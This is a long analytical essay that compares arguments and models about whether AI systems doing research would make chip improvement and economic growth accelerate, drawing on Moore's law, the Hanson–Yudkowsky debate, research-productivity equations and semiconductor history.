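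Suppose the doubling time starts at 24 months. Yudkowsky's equation reaches infinity after 34.6 months, and by then Kurzweil's has produced about two and a half doublings. Kurzweil's is still fast because, with the constants set to one, the doubling time halves every 24 months. In the fit to the 49 machines, it takes 57 years to halve. The form of Kurzweil's equation rules out an infinity, but the pace depends on the constants, which the comparison with a network of users doesn't supply.

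The historical data can't show that an infinity is impossible, either. On Kurzweil's curve, the doubling time falls by a fixed percentage each year, from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. If it had fallen between the same two values by a fixed number of days each year, growth would be hyperbolic and would reach infinity around 2042. The doubling times in the two versions never differ by more than about five months during the century, and forty-nine machines, chosen for being famous, are too few to tell the versions apart. Kurzweil chose between them based on his view of what is physically plausible, which may well be right, rather than on the data.

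### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses a much longer record, fitting equations to 54 estimates of the world's total output over two million years. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. A sequence of exponential "modes", each with its own steady doubling time, had an average error below 2%. In the version Hanson preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would double every 6.3 years once the transition to industry was complete. Output was actually doubling about every 15 years, which Hanson attributed to the transition still being under way.

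A sum of four exponentials fits better partly because it has eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. In a fairer test, Hanson fitted his models only to data from before 1900 and then forecast the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the shift to industry too late.

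Each new mode of growth was about 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next is faster by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Only two of the three jumps, to farming and to industry, took place within the human economy. The third, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations, compares two different quantities.

Ten years later, Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, gave a slightly wider range of a week to a month. It described the past two jumps as 60-fold and 250-fold. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so his range fits better with the 6.3 years in the earlier paper. Hanson wrote that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable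 change. He thought the most likely cause was a machine that can replace human labour across most tasks, since labour earns about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no single industry is large enough to have such an effect.

During the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas, the programmer Hal Finney suggested that computers would soon hold far more thinking power than humanity, and that problem-solving ability might rise by a similar factor. Hanson replied in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) that even if total computer power is what matters, and it keeps growing "at present rates even when it dominates the economy", it would double about every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

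Later that month Hanson sketched a reason. He argued that labour force growth now limits economic growth, and that AI systems or copied minds would remove that limit because anyone could make more of them. The next limit would be how fast each worker becomes more productive. If better computers were the main source of productivity, the economy would grow as fast as hardware improves. He called his historical trendline the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity, but said a theoretical model of the change would add a lot more confidence.

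This argument assumes that the two-year doubling time for chips would not change. By the time of the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson expected computers to improve more quickly than before. A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, and both wider use and more research speed up innovation. He didn't say how much more quickly computers would improve. His position therefore supports a steady rate of growth after the transition, but not the old rate for chips.

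One reason to expect growth to settle at a steady rate is that slow inputs limit the gains from fast ones. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, observed that computing power had doubled every two years for half a century without a matching rise in economic growth. Hardware became cheap, but training people who understood both computers and the business they served did not. Similarly, nearly free electricity would have only a small effect at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. He thought people who expected the whole economy to speed up to the pace of computing had overlooked physical processes that take a fixed time.

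### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Yudkowsky's disagreement with Kurzweil began the first time the two were in the same room, when Yudkowsky asked about a graph that extended Moore's law until a $1,000 computer matched the power of one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion. He asked whether it made sense to assume that a trend produced by humans would continue unchanged once minds with a billion times as much computing power existed. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky warns against treating this off-the-cuff answer as a settled position, and notes that Kurzweil may have changed his mind since.

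As part of his criticism, Yudkowsky argues that his own series, in which each doubling time is half the one before, is as naive an extrapolation as a constant doubling time and fits the record equally well. He uses it to show that "the trend continues" can mean more than one thing once AIs do the research, and doesn't offer it as a forecast.

The Lucas critique gives a general reason to doubt the calendar version. Because some relationships break down when policy changes, Lucas proposed modeling the underlying things that do not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. For chips, Yudkowsky proposes a curve of how much knowledge each improvement requires and an account of how fast researchers of a given kind acquire knowledge. The doubling time would follow from both. He illustrates this with the extreme case of minds running a million times faster than ours.

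Hanson's reply draws on a finding in psychology that people forecast badly when they reason from the details of a plan. For example, they predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year. The more detail they imagine, the more optimistic and less accurate their forecasts become. Psychologists call a forecast from similar past cases the outside view. In posts that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson warned that people who abandon the outside view always have a reason why their own case is different, as investors did about internet companies in the 1990s. He also objected to inventing concepts for the occasion. He wrote that a new abstraction should prove useful on familiar problems before people apply it to distant ones, because "far is just the wrong place to try new things". He later repeated in *Vet Abstractions* that this is his main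 criticism of discussions of AI risk.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the two men's blog posts from 2008, Hanson described feedback loops in which people use tools to improve other tools, then use those to improve the first. He argued that such loops are common and usually run out quickly, and counted at most three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His example of an ordinary loop was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. His tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large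 community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips". Better tools helped the team a little, but not enough to speed up the next round of toolmaking. The distinction is fair, and it means that Engelbart's case is evidence about researchers who use better tools but has little bearing on researchers who think faster. The need for thousands of small insights remains a problem for Yudkowsky, because many of them come from using a product in the world, which happens at the speed of its users.

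The outside view has its own weakness, because someone has to choose the past cases. Yudkowsky points out that one person may compare self-improving AI to the invention of farming, another to the origin of life, and a third to the panic over the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. Last year's shopping is a good guide to this year's because the two are so similar. Farming and industry changed how people worked and how many people there were, but not how fast they thought, so they are a poor guide to what happens when the speed of thought changes.

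Yudkowsky's case against a strict calendar rule succeeds, but Hanson never held that rule, and Yudkowsky says it would be unfair to treat his exchange with Kurzweil as a model of his debate with Hanson. The economy Hanson describes, which doubles every few weeks, would be very different from today's. The two disagree about whether growth would then settle at a constant rate or keep accelerating. Hanson offers a numerical estimate based on very few cases, while Yudkowsky offers a causal argument for the direction of the change and concedes that it gives only "vague qualitative predictions".

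### Could difficulty keep pace with the researchers?

As AI researchers speed up, the doubling time can stay near its old course only if each doubling takes correspondingly more work. Kurzweil's reply in 2001 seemed to suggest this, with the difficulty of improving chips growing at the same rate as machines' ability to solve problems. His essay of the same year imagines scientists who think a thousand times as fast as today's, for whom "one year would be like a millennium". If such scientists were at work in 2049, when his curve has a doubling time of eight months, each doubling would take them more than 600 years of their own time, compared with a little over one year for human researchers in 2000.

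Yudkowsky objected that it would be a remarkable coincidence if chips became so much harder to improve just as AI systems started doing the research. This might be less of a coincidence than he supposed, for two reasons.

Jed, the former Intel employee who commented on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, noted that design cycles had stayed about the same length while computers became hundreds of times more powerful, because the chips had also become hundreds of times more complex and much faster. When designers get computers with twice as many transistors, the next chip they design also has twice as many to simulate. The difficulty of this part of the work therefore rises in step with the power of the machines, and the same reason would apply if AI systems did the designing.

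The other reason is commercial, and Yudkowsky himself mentions it in the same discussion as a possible explanation of Moore's law. Customers may value each doubling about equally, in which case Intel would spend only what it takes to deliver the next doubling on schedule. Faster researchers would then make each doubling cheaper but not sooner. This would be a real reason for the trend to hold, but it depends on who the customers are. A company whose own researchers run on the chips would work faster after each doubling, so it would have good reason to pay for the next one early.

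Jed's point applies to simulation, where a computer must calculate the behaviour of every part of the chip. Human work has not grown in the same proportion. Yudkowsky cites Carl Shulman's remark that "Intel does not employ 343 million people". If human work keeps growing more slowly than chip power, researchers who speed up as fast as the chips do would outpace the growing difficulty, at least in the parts that depend on thinking.

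## The case that rising difficulty would cancel the speed-up

Researchers who think twice as fast will finish the next chip in half the time only if it takes no more thought than the last one. If it takes twice as much thought, they need the same time, and if it takes four times as much, they need twice as long. The philosopher David Thorstad and the computer scientist Ed Felten both argue that the returns to more thought diminish, and that this would keep self-improving machines from improving at a runaway pace. Economists who study research use an equation that reduces much of the dispute to a comparison of two numbers.

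### Thorstad's fishing pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are caught first. The rest are deeper and warier, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to weeks. He finds the same pattern in drug and agricultural research. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

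Thorstad argues that the exhaustion of easy discoveries would slow AI researchers too, because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". He grants that human researchers struggle partly because they have to master an ever larger body of knowledge, and that machines would do this well. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of improvement.

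The best reply is that gains in speed compound too. Suppose each doubling of chip speed takes 5% more research than the one before. After twenty doublings, the next one takes 2.7 times as much research as the first did, but AI researchers running on the chips work a million times as fast. The research needed would have to double each time to cancel the speed-up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more general result for several fields of research that feed into one another. Automation can offset diminishing returns, and growth becomes explosive if the feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns.

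Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. He gives falling productivity as one of five reasons to doubt explosive growth, along with bottlenecks and physical limits. He also argues that such an extraordinary forecast needs much better evidence than its defenders have given.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated a machine's rate of improvement by dividing the effort applied to improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement requires. He assumed that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the machine's intelligence. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Moravec's equation for humans and machines working together gives almost the same figures if the old doubling time is 18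 months and machines start out contributing as much as humans.

Bostrom defended the assumption of falling recalcitrance by appealing to Moore's law. If capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, each unit of improvement must be getting easier. In the working-paper version of his article, Thorstad (2022) replies that effort was not constant. The research needed for each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument also treated a growing workforce as fixed. The correction removes Bostrom's support for his assumption, but it doesn't show that AI researchers would slow down. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies chip performance by about three million, far more than the eighteenfold rise in research.

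Thorstad also objects to generalising from a single favourable moment. Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately more intelligent machine. His evidence was that Alan Turing, whose abilities were not far above the average person's, helped to create the computer. Thorstad answers that Turing worked when easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still doubt that they will stay high as machines improve by many orders of magnitude.

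World population shows how such growth can end. A model published in 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use the same history to illustrate acceleration. Starting from the year 0, successive doublings took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, because more people had more ideas about how to grow food. Both accounts fit the record, since population growth accelerated for two thousand years and then stopped accelerating. Davidson and his co-authors also expect returns to fall eventually, which would make any acceleration one part of an S-shaped curve. They disagree with Thorstad about how much improvement comes before growth slows.

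### Felten's chess programs

Felten made his argument in 2018 on Princeton CITP's blog, using chess as his example. A player whose Elo rating is 100 points above an opponent's is expected to score 64% of the points in their games. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially.

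Felten reasoned that if designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. After a time T, it would be roughly proportional to T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line, so each doubling would take almost twice as long as the last. He didn't claim to know that design is like chess, which he regarded as a question for computational complexity theory, the study of how much more one can achieve with more computation. But he found such diminishing returns very plausible.

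Some readers objected that the straight line was a product of the rating scale. Felten agreed in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that exponentiating the ratings gives a scale that makes exactly the same predictions but shows exponential progress. At the 50 points a year he cited, a program's odds against a fixed opponent double about every 2.4 years. He still preferred Elo, which chess officials had adopted long before the debate about AI and which the US Chess Federation uses to sort players into classes of equal width. But a scale convenient for sorting human players does not necessarily measure how much research a mind can do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess is better described as linear or exponential.

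A more useful unit is the computing time that an improved program saves. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies this unit to Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the rating gain from each improvement. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating by the same amount. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated the returns to research, r, at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

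This estimate is below the threshold of one, so it gives Felten some support, though it doesn't rule out a value above one. If chess programs did their own research and r were 0.83, each doubling of their efficiency would take about 15% longer than the last. That slowdown would be much milder than the one in Felten's formula, even though both are based on chess.

Thorstad relies on a wider version of Felten's pattern. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that if intelligence had risen in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

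Intelligence may well grow more slowly than computing power, but faster chips can speed up chip research without making anyone more intelligent. An AI researcher running at double speed does two days' work in one, and a second copy can work on a different problem. The logarithm matters when extra computing is used to get a better answer to one question. Both uses of computing came up in the discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper that Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote with a colleague in reply to sceptics such as Thorstad. A commenter noted that language models need exponentially more computing for linear gains in accuracy. The colleague replied that copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel. The commenter then asked whether five copies of a chatbot suggesting ideas for the same project would produce ideas five times as good.

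### The economists' equation

Economists represent both difficulties, harder problems and overlapping work, with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in the whole economy. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine, according to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate its parameters. With A for the level of technology, here the speed of chips, and R for research effort, it is

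(1/A) dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of the technology, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce helps. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ = 0.5, doubling it multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

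The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the work gets harder, an effect called "fishing out". If β = 0, the same team keeps the same growth rate forever. With each doubling of the technology, the team's growth rate halves if β = 1 and falls to a quarter if β = 2.

For the growth rate to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of the technology then requires research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the workforce has to grow by 15% per doubling, and with β = 1 it has to double. Writing g_A and g_R for the growth rates of technology and effort, the condition is

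λ g_R = β g_A, so g_A / g_R = λ/β = r

A workforce that grows exponentially therefore produces exponential progress for any positive β and λ, so Moore's law can hold even as research keeps getting harder. But if the workforce stopped growing, the doubling time would start to lengthen.

The ratio r is the same quantity as Moravec's exponent. When λ = 1 and W, the total research done so far, is large, solving the equation gives A proportional to W^(1/β). This is Moravec's V = W^r with r = 1/β. Setting β = 0 gives his more optimistic V = exp(W).

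Yudkowsky's two readings of Moore's law are also special cases. If β = 0 and λ = 1, a fixed team doubles chip speed at regular intervals of its own working time. If both exponents are zero, chip speed doubles at regular intervals of calendar time, regardless of research effort.

It is hard to show from data that research effort matters at all. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort makes the equation fit significantly better than setting λ to zero, so the data often can't settle which measure is right. For a chess program, one could count only the developers of the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow much faster. Spending is also a doubtful measure, because part of a doubled budget goes into higher wages, and new hires may be less productive than existing staff.

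### When researchers run on the chips

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of machines, and that upgrading the machines raises their research output in proportion to chip speed. Then R = cA, where c is a constant, and the equation becomes

(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doubling times shrink if λ is greater than β (that is, if r > 1), stay constant if r = 1, and lengthen if r < 1.

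| λ | β | r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 24 months | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 times as long |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 24 months | 13.8 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 0.57 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 24 months | 24 | 24 | 24 | the same |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 24 months | 48 | 96 | 192 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 24 months | 18.2 | 13.8 | 10.4 | 0.76 times |

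The top row is Yudkowsky's original series, in which chips never get harder to improve. In the second row, each doubling takes 15% more research than the one before, but researchers twice as fast still finish it in little more than half the time. Rising difficulty of this size delays the infinity only from 48 months to 56. With β = 1, the work doubles along with the researchers' speed, which reproduces the steady trend that Kurzweil's simple model assumed. With β = 2, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, so four doublings need thirty years, compared with eight on the old trend.

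r could plausibly be below 1. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.32 for the US economy as a whole and got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. At 0.32 with λ = 1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. For chips, however, Davidson and colleagues put r well above 1.

Even when r is below 1, the feedback can still raise the pace of progress, provided the number of chips also grows, but progress won't keep accelerating. Take λ = 1 and β = 2. If human research effort doubles every year, chips double in speed every two years. Suppose AI researchers replace the humans, and the number of chips they run on doubles every year. Research effort then grows because the chips get faster as well as more numerous, and chip speed eventually doubles every year. In general, the steady pace is 1/(1 − r) times what it would be if effort grew only as fast as the number of chips.

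The last row of the table has the same r as the second, but the acceleration is much slower, and all its doublings together take 99 months. These two rows are hard to tell apart using the history of chips. If research effort doubled every ten years and chip speed every two, r would be 5, and both pairs of exponents would fit equally well. We could distinguish them only if the growth rate of effort changed, as it would if AI researchers arrived. An estimate of r can therefore show whether doubling times would shrink, but not how quickly.

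These calculations also treat λ and β as fixed while research effort grows far beyond historical levels. A forum post on AI software, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argues that using the equation so far outside observed conditions is likely to mislead. Raising the number of researchers in the equation can overstate progress, because research is hard to divide among many people and needs computing power for experiments.

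### More researchers or faster researchers

The equation treats all research effort as one quantity, but a better chip can increase effort either by running more AI researchers or by running the same ones faster. The evidence for λ comes from cases where people were added. Erdil and colleagues cite Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves's review of earlier estimates, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to increasing research inputs.

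Speeding up a team doesn't create this kind of waste. If everything in a laboratory, including its experiments, runs s times as fast, the growth rate rises by a factor of s, and not by s^λ. With n researchers working at speed s, the equation is

(1/A) dA/dt = θ s n^λ A^(−β)

This quantifies Yudkowsky's claim that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Both teams put in ten thousand researcher-years. If λ = 0.5 and difficulty doesn't rise, the large team makes a tenth as much progress as the small one.

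It also changes the threshold. If faster chips are used to run more researchers, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, as before. If they are used to make each researcher think faster, each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the last, so doubling times shrink whenever β is below 1, whatever λ is. The table shows both uses for λ = 0.5.

| β | r = λ/β | Next doubling if chips run more researchers | Next doubling if chips run faster researchers |
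|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.76 times as long | 0.54 times as long |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.15 times as long | 0.81 times as long |

In the lower row, someone who measured r from the growth of a human workforce would find it below 1 and conclude that AI researchers could not keep accelerating. That would be correct if the AI researchers only grew in number, but if they used the same chips to think faster, they would still shorten each doubling. An r estimated from human numbers can therefore understate the effect of faster thinking. However, nobody has measured that effect directly, and the exponent of one comes from assuming that the whole laboratory speeds up together.

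If thinking speeds up but experiments don't, the researchers spend more of their time waiting for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore makes research effort depend on two inputs, researchers' work and the computing power available for experiments, and applies λ to the combination.

Copies of an AI researcher may also differ from additional human staff. Davidson's co-author on *rebooting the singularity* asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI laboratory. A firm that keeps hiring has to accept less able candidates, while every copy of Ava would be as good as the original, which could make λ higher for copies than for people. The commenter agreed that a few copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all her blind spots. The commenter thought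 science advances through disagreement between people who think differently. This objection is weaker if copies can train in different fields and develop different views, as the co-author expected, but no human workforce has tested either claim.

How much λ matters depends on whether better chips increase the number of AI researchers or the speed of each one. Chips now improve mainly through parallelism, so they may do more to increase the number. To the extent that they do, duplicated work would slow the acceleration, and doubling times would shrink only if λ is greater than β.

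## What has driven progress in chips

The steady trend in chips combines several kinds of engineering progress, some of which have since stopped. Cleverer design is an example from Moore's 1975 breakdown of the growth in components per chip. Larger chips and finer lines together multiplied the number of components by 640 in sixteen years, a doubling every 1.7 years, and cleverer design shortened the doubling time to one year. Moore expected the gains from design to run out because the densest memory chip of 1975 needed no electrical contacts inside its storage array, which left designers almost no wasted surface to recover. Without those gains, the doubling time would return to roughly 1.7 years.

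### Smaller transistors and the end of Dennard scaling

Most of the later gains came from making transistors smaller. Chipmakers print circuits onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, by shining light through a patterned mask. Each new generation of printing equipment and materials, known as a technology node, shrank the smallest printable dimension by 30%. A transistor 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide covers 0.49 times the area, so twice as many fit in the same space. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, expresses the effect on cost as a product:

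cost per transistor = processing cost per area of working silicon × area per transistor

Processing became more expensive with each node, but the industry occasionally moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per area back down. That cost therefore stayed roughly constant over long periods, and the cost per transistor halved with each node. Nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years after that, so the cost per transistor fell by 21% a year at first and later by almost 30%.

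The last move to larger wafers came around 2002. Intel expected another for its 2012 node, but it never happened. Between 2002 and 2014, according to figures Intel showed its shareholders, the area per transistor fell to about 4% of its 2002 value, while the processing cost per unit of area rose 2.5-fold. Transistor density doubled every 2.6 years, but the cost per transistor took nearly four years to halve.

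Smaller transistors were also faster, for a reason that Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out in 1974. Suppose engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor by 30% and also reduce its voltage by 30%. It then switches in 0.7 times the time, so it can run at 1.4 times the frequency. The power it uses is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), to the square of the voltage, and to the frequency. These change by factors of 0.7, 0.7² and 1/0.7:

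0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49

Under Dennard scaling, when transistors shrink to a new node, each one uses half the power and takes up half the space, so the chip gives off no more heat per unit of area. Each node gave twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, for the same power, a potential 2.9-fold gain in computation. Computation could therefore double every two years with a new node every three years, or every 16 months with a new node every two years. Bohr (2007) writes in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that the scaling rule became "a roadmap for the semiconductor industry".

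Dennard scaling ended when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A switched-off transistor still leaks current, and the leakage rises exponentially as its switching voltage falls. If the voltage stays fixed, the middle factor in the calculation is 1 instead of 0.49, and the power per transistor does not fall. Twice as many transistors in the same area, each running 1.4 times as fast, then give off twice the heat. Around 2003 and 2004 this heat became too expensive to remove, and chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds.

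Flamm measured the effect using standard test programs run on Intel's desktop processors. From 1995 to 2000, performance rose by 58% to 64% a year, doubling about every year and a half. From 2000 to 2004 it doubled every 2.4 years, and from 2005 to 2016 every three to four and a half years. New nodes kept arriving every two years until 2014, so for a decade transistors improved close to schedule while the speed of a single program fell far behind.

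Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This speeds up only work that a programmer can divide among the cores. If 5% of a program's steps have to run one after another, no number of cores can make it more than twenty times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Heat also became a problem again, because a chip with many small cores may be unable to run them all at full speed at once.

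Amdahl's law limits AI programs less because they consist mostly of multiplications that can be done in parallel. Rahman attributes the growth in AI chip performance to rising transistor counts, other improvements in manufacturing, and designs specialised for AI, such as tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers together. Like the cleverness of Moore's day, specialisation and shorter number formats get more out of the same transistors. They may also run out in the same way, as number formats nearly have.

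### The current pace

In November 2026, Epoch AI still gave a doubling time of 1.7 years for the performance per dollar of AI chips, or growth of 49% a year. Shorter number formats don't account for this growth, because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Prices do affect the figure. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, partly because the calculation values it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while it values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit.

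Performance per watt has doubled about every two years. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, calculated this for 16-bit arithmetic before Nvidia's Blackwell chips went on sale. The most efficient chip at the time was one of Meta's, which performed 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for Nvidia's H100.

These rates are faster than many people expected after Dennard scaling ended. Flamm predicted that the cost of computing, including its energy cost, would fall much more slowly than in the past. A 49% annual gain in performance per dollar cuts the cost of a given amount of computation by a third each year, slightly more than the 20% to 30% annual fall that Flamm calculated for transistors in the best decades. The comparison is rough because one figure is based on the peak performance of specialised chips and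 the other on the manufacturing cost of transistors in general. But it suggests that specialised design has made up for much of what chipmakers lost when transistors stopped getting faster.

### Calendar time or production experience

A rule that predicts chip progress from the date works only if the causes of that progress keep growing steadily. One possible cause is production. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. This pattern, called Wright's law or the experience curve, may arise because manufacturers learn by doing.

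In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law against a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, aluminium and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each technology and each year, they fitted the formulas using only the data up to that year, forecast the later costs, and measured the errors. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as accurate. The errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

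They also tested a formula that depends only on the current year's production, which would be right if costs fell because factories became larger. It forecast worse in the short term but not much worse overall, so economies of scale may explain a good deal of what looks like learning. They also tried a formula that combined time with cumulative production. It fitted the past well, but they dropped it from the comparison because its forecasts were so erratic.

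The two main laws perform alike for a mathematical reason that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Write them as

Moore: cost = B e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = C x^(−w)

where t is time, x is the total number of units produced so far, and the other letters are constants. If total production also grows exponentially, x = A e^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g. Putting this into Moore's formula turns it into Wright's, with w = m/g. For example, if cost halves every two years and production doubles every year, then w is 0.5, and each doubling of production goes with a 29% fall in cost. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the fitted values of w lay close to m/g.

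If cumulative research effort grows exponentially at a rate h, the same substitution gives the returns to research as r = m/h. All three explanations can therefore fit the same history equally well, but their predictions differ if AI multiplies research while production continues as before. The table shows these predictions for a technology whose cost has been halving every 24 months, assuming that ten times the research effort does ten times as much work.

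| What sets the pace | Research effort rises tenfold, production unchanged | Production grows twice as fast, research unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 24 months | 24 months |
| Production experience | 24 months | falls towards 12 months |
| Research effort | 2 to 3 months at first | 24 months |

Nagy and colleagues noted that they could not choose between Moore's law and Wright's law because their database had too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law overestimated progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

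The growth rates for AI chips fit an experience curve well, but they would fit equally well if production had no effect on cost. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year. If cumulative production grows as fast, the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar corresponds to a 26% fall in cost with every doubling of production. This figure comes only from applying Sahal's formula to the two growth rates.

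Causation may even run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose the price of a chip falls by 20% a year for reasons unrelated to production, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by about 1.8%, the value Irwin and Klenow (1994) used for memory chips in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. Sales then grow by 49% a year, and the price falls by 32% with each doubling of cumulative production. On a graph, this looks like a steep experience curve, even though nobody has learned anything from production. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), the economist William Nordhaus showed that the difficulty of separating learning from outside progress is a fundamental statistical problem. The paper also cites work showing that simple experience curves miss an important contribution from research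 and development.

War production gives a better test, because governments order weapons out of need, not because prices have fallen. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, studied military products in the Second World War, for which time, annual output and cumulative output were only weakly correlated. They concluded that production experience and outside causes contributed roughly equally to lower costs. The outside causes could include research done elsewhere, so the finding doesn't support a rule that progress depends only on the passage of time.

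If a similar split held for chips, the effect of AI researchers would depend on how research and production experience combine. Suppose the doubling time is 24 months and research becomes ten times as fast. If research and experience reduce costs independently, the half of progress that comes from research speeds up tenfold, and the doubling time falls to 4.4 months. If every new chip needs twelve months of research followed by twelve months of production experience, the doubling time falls only to 13.2 months.

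### Learning in memory-chip factories

Memory chips are useful for studying how firms learn from production experience because each generation is a standard product that many firms make. Early in a generation, up to 90% of the chips may be defective. With enough production runs, engineers can find and remove the causes until the defective share falls below 10%.

Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of memory chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits, using quarterly sales from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. Firms do not publish their production costs, so the economists inferred them from prices, market shares and a model of competition. On average, cost fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, ranging from 10% to 27% across generations. An older, widely quoted figure of 28% came from comparing average prices with total output, without allowing for other causes. A firm learned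 about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one.

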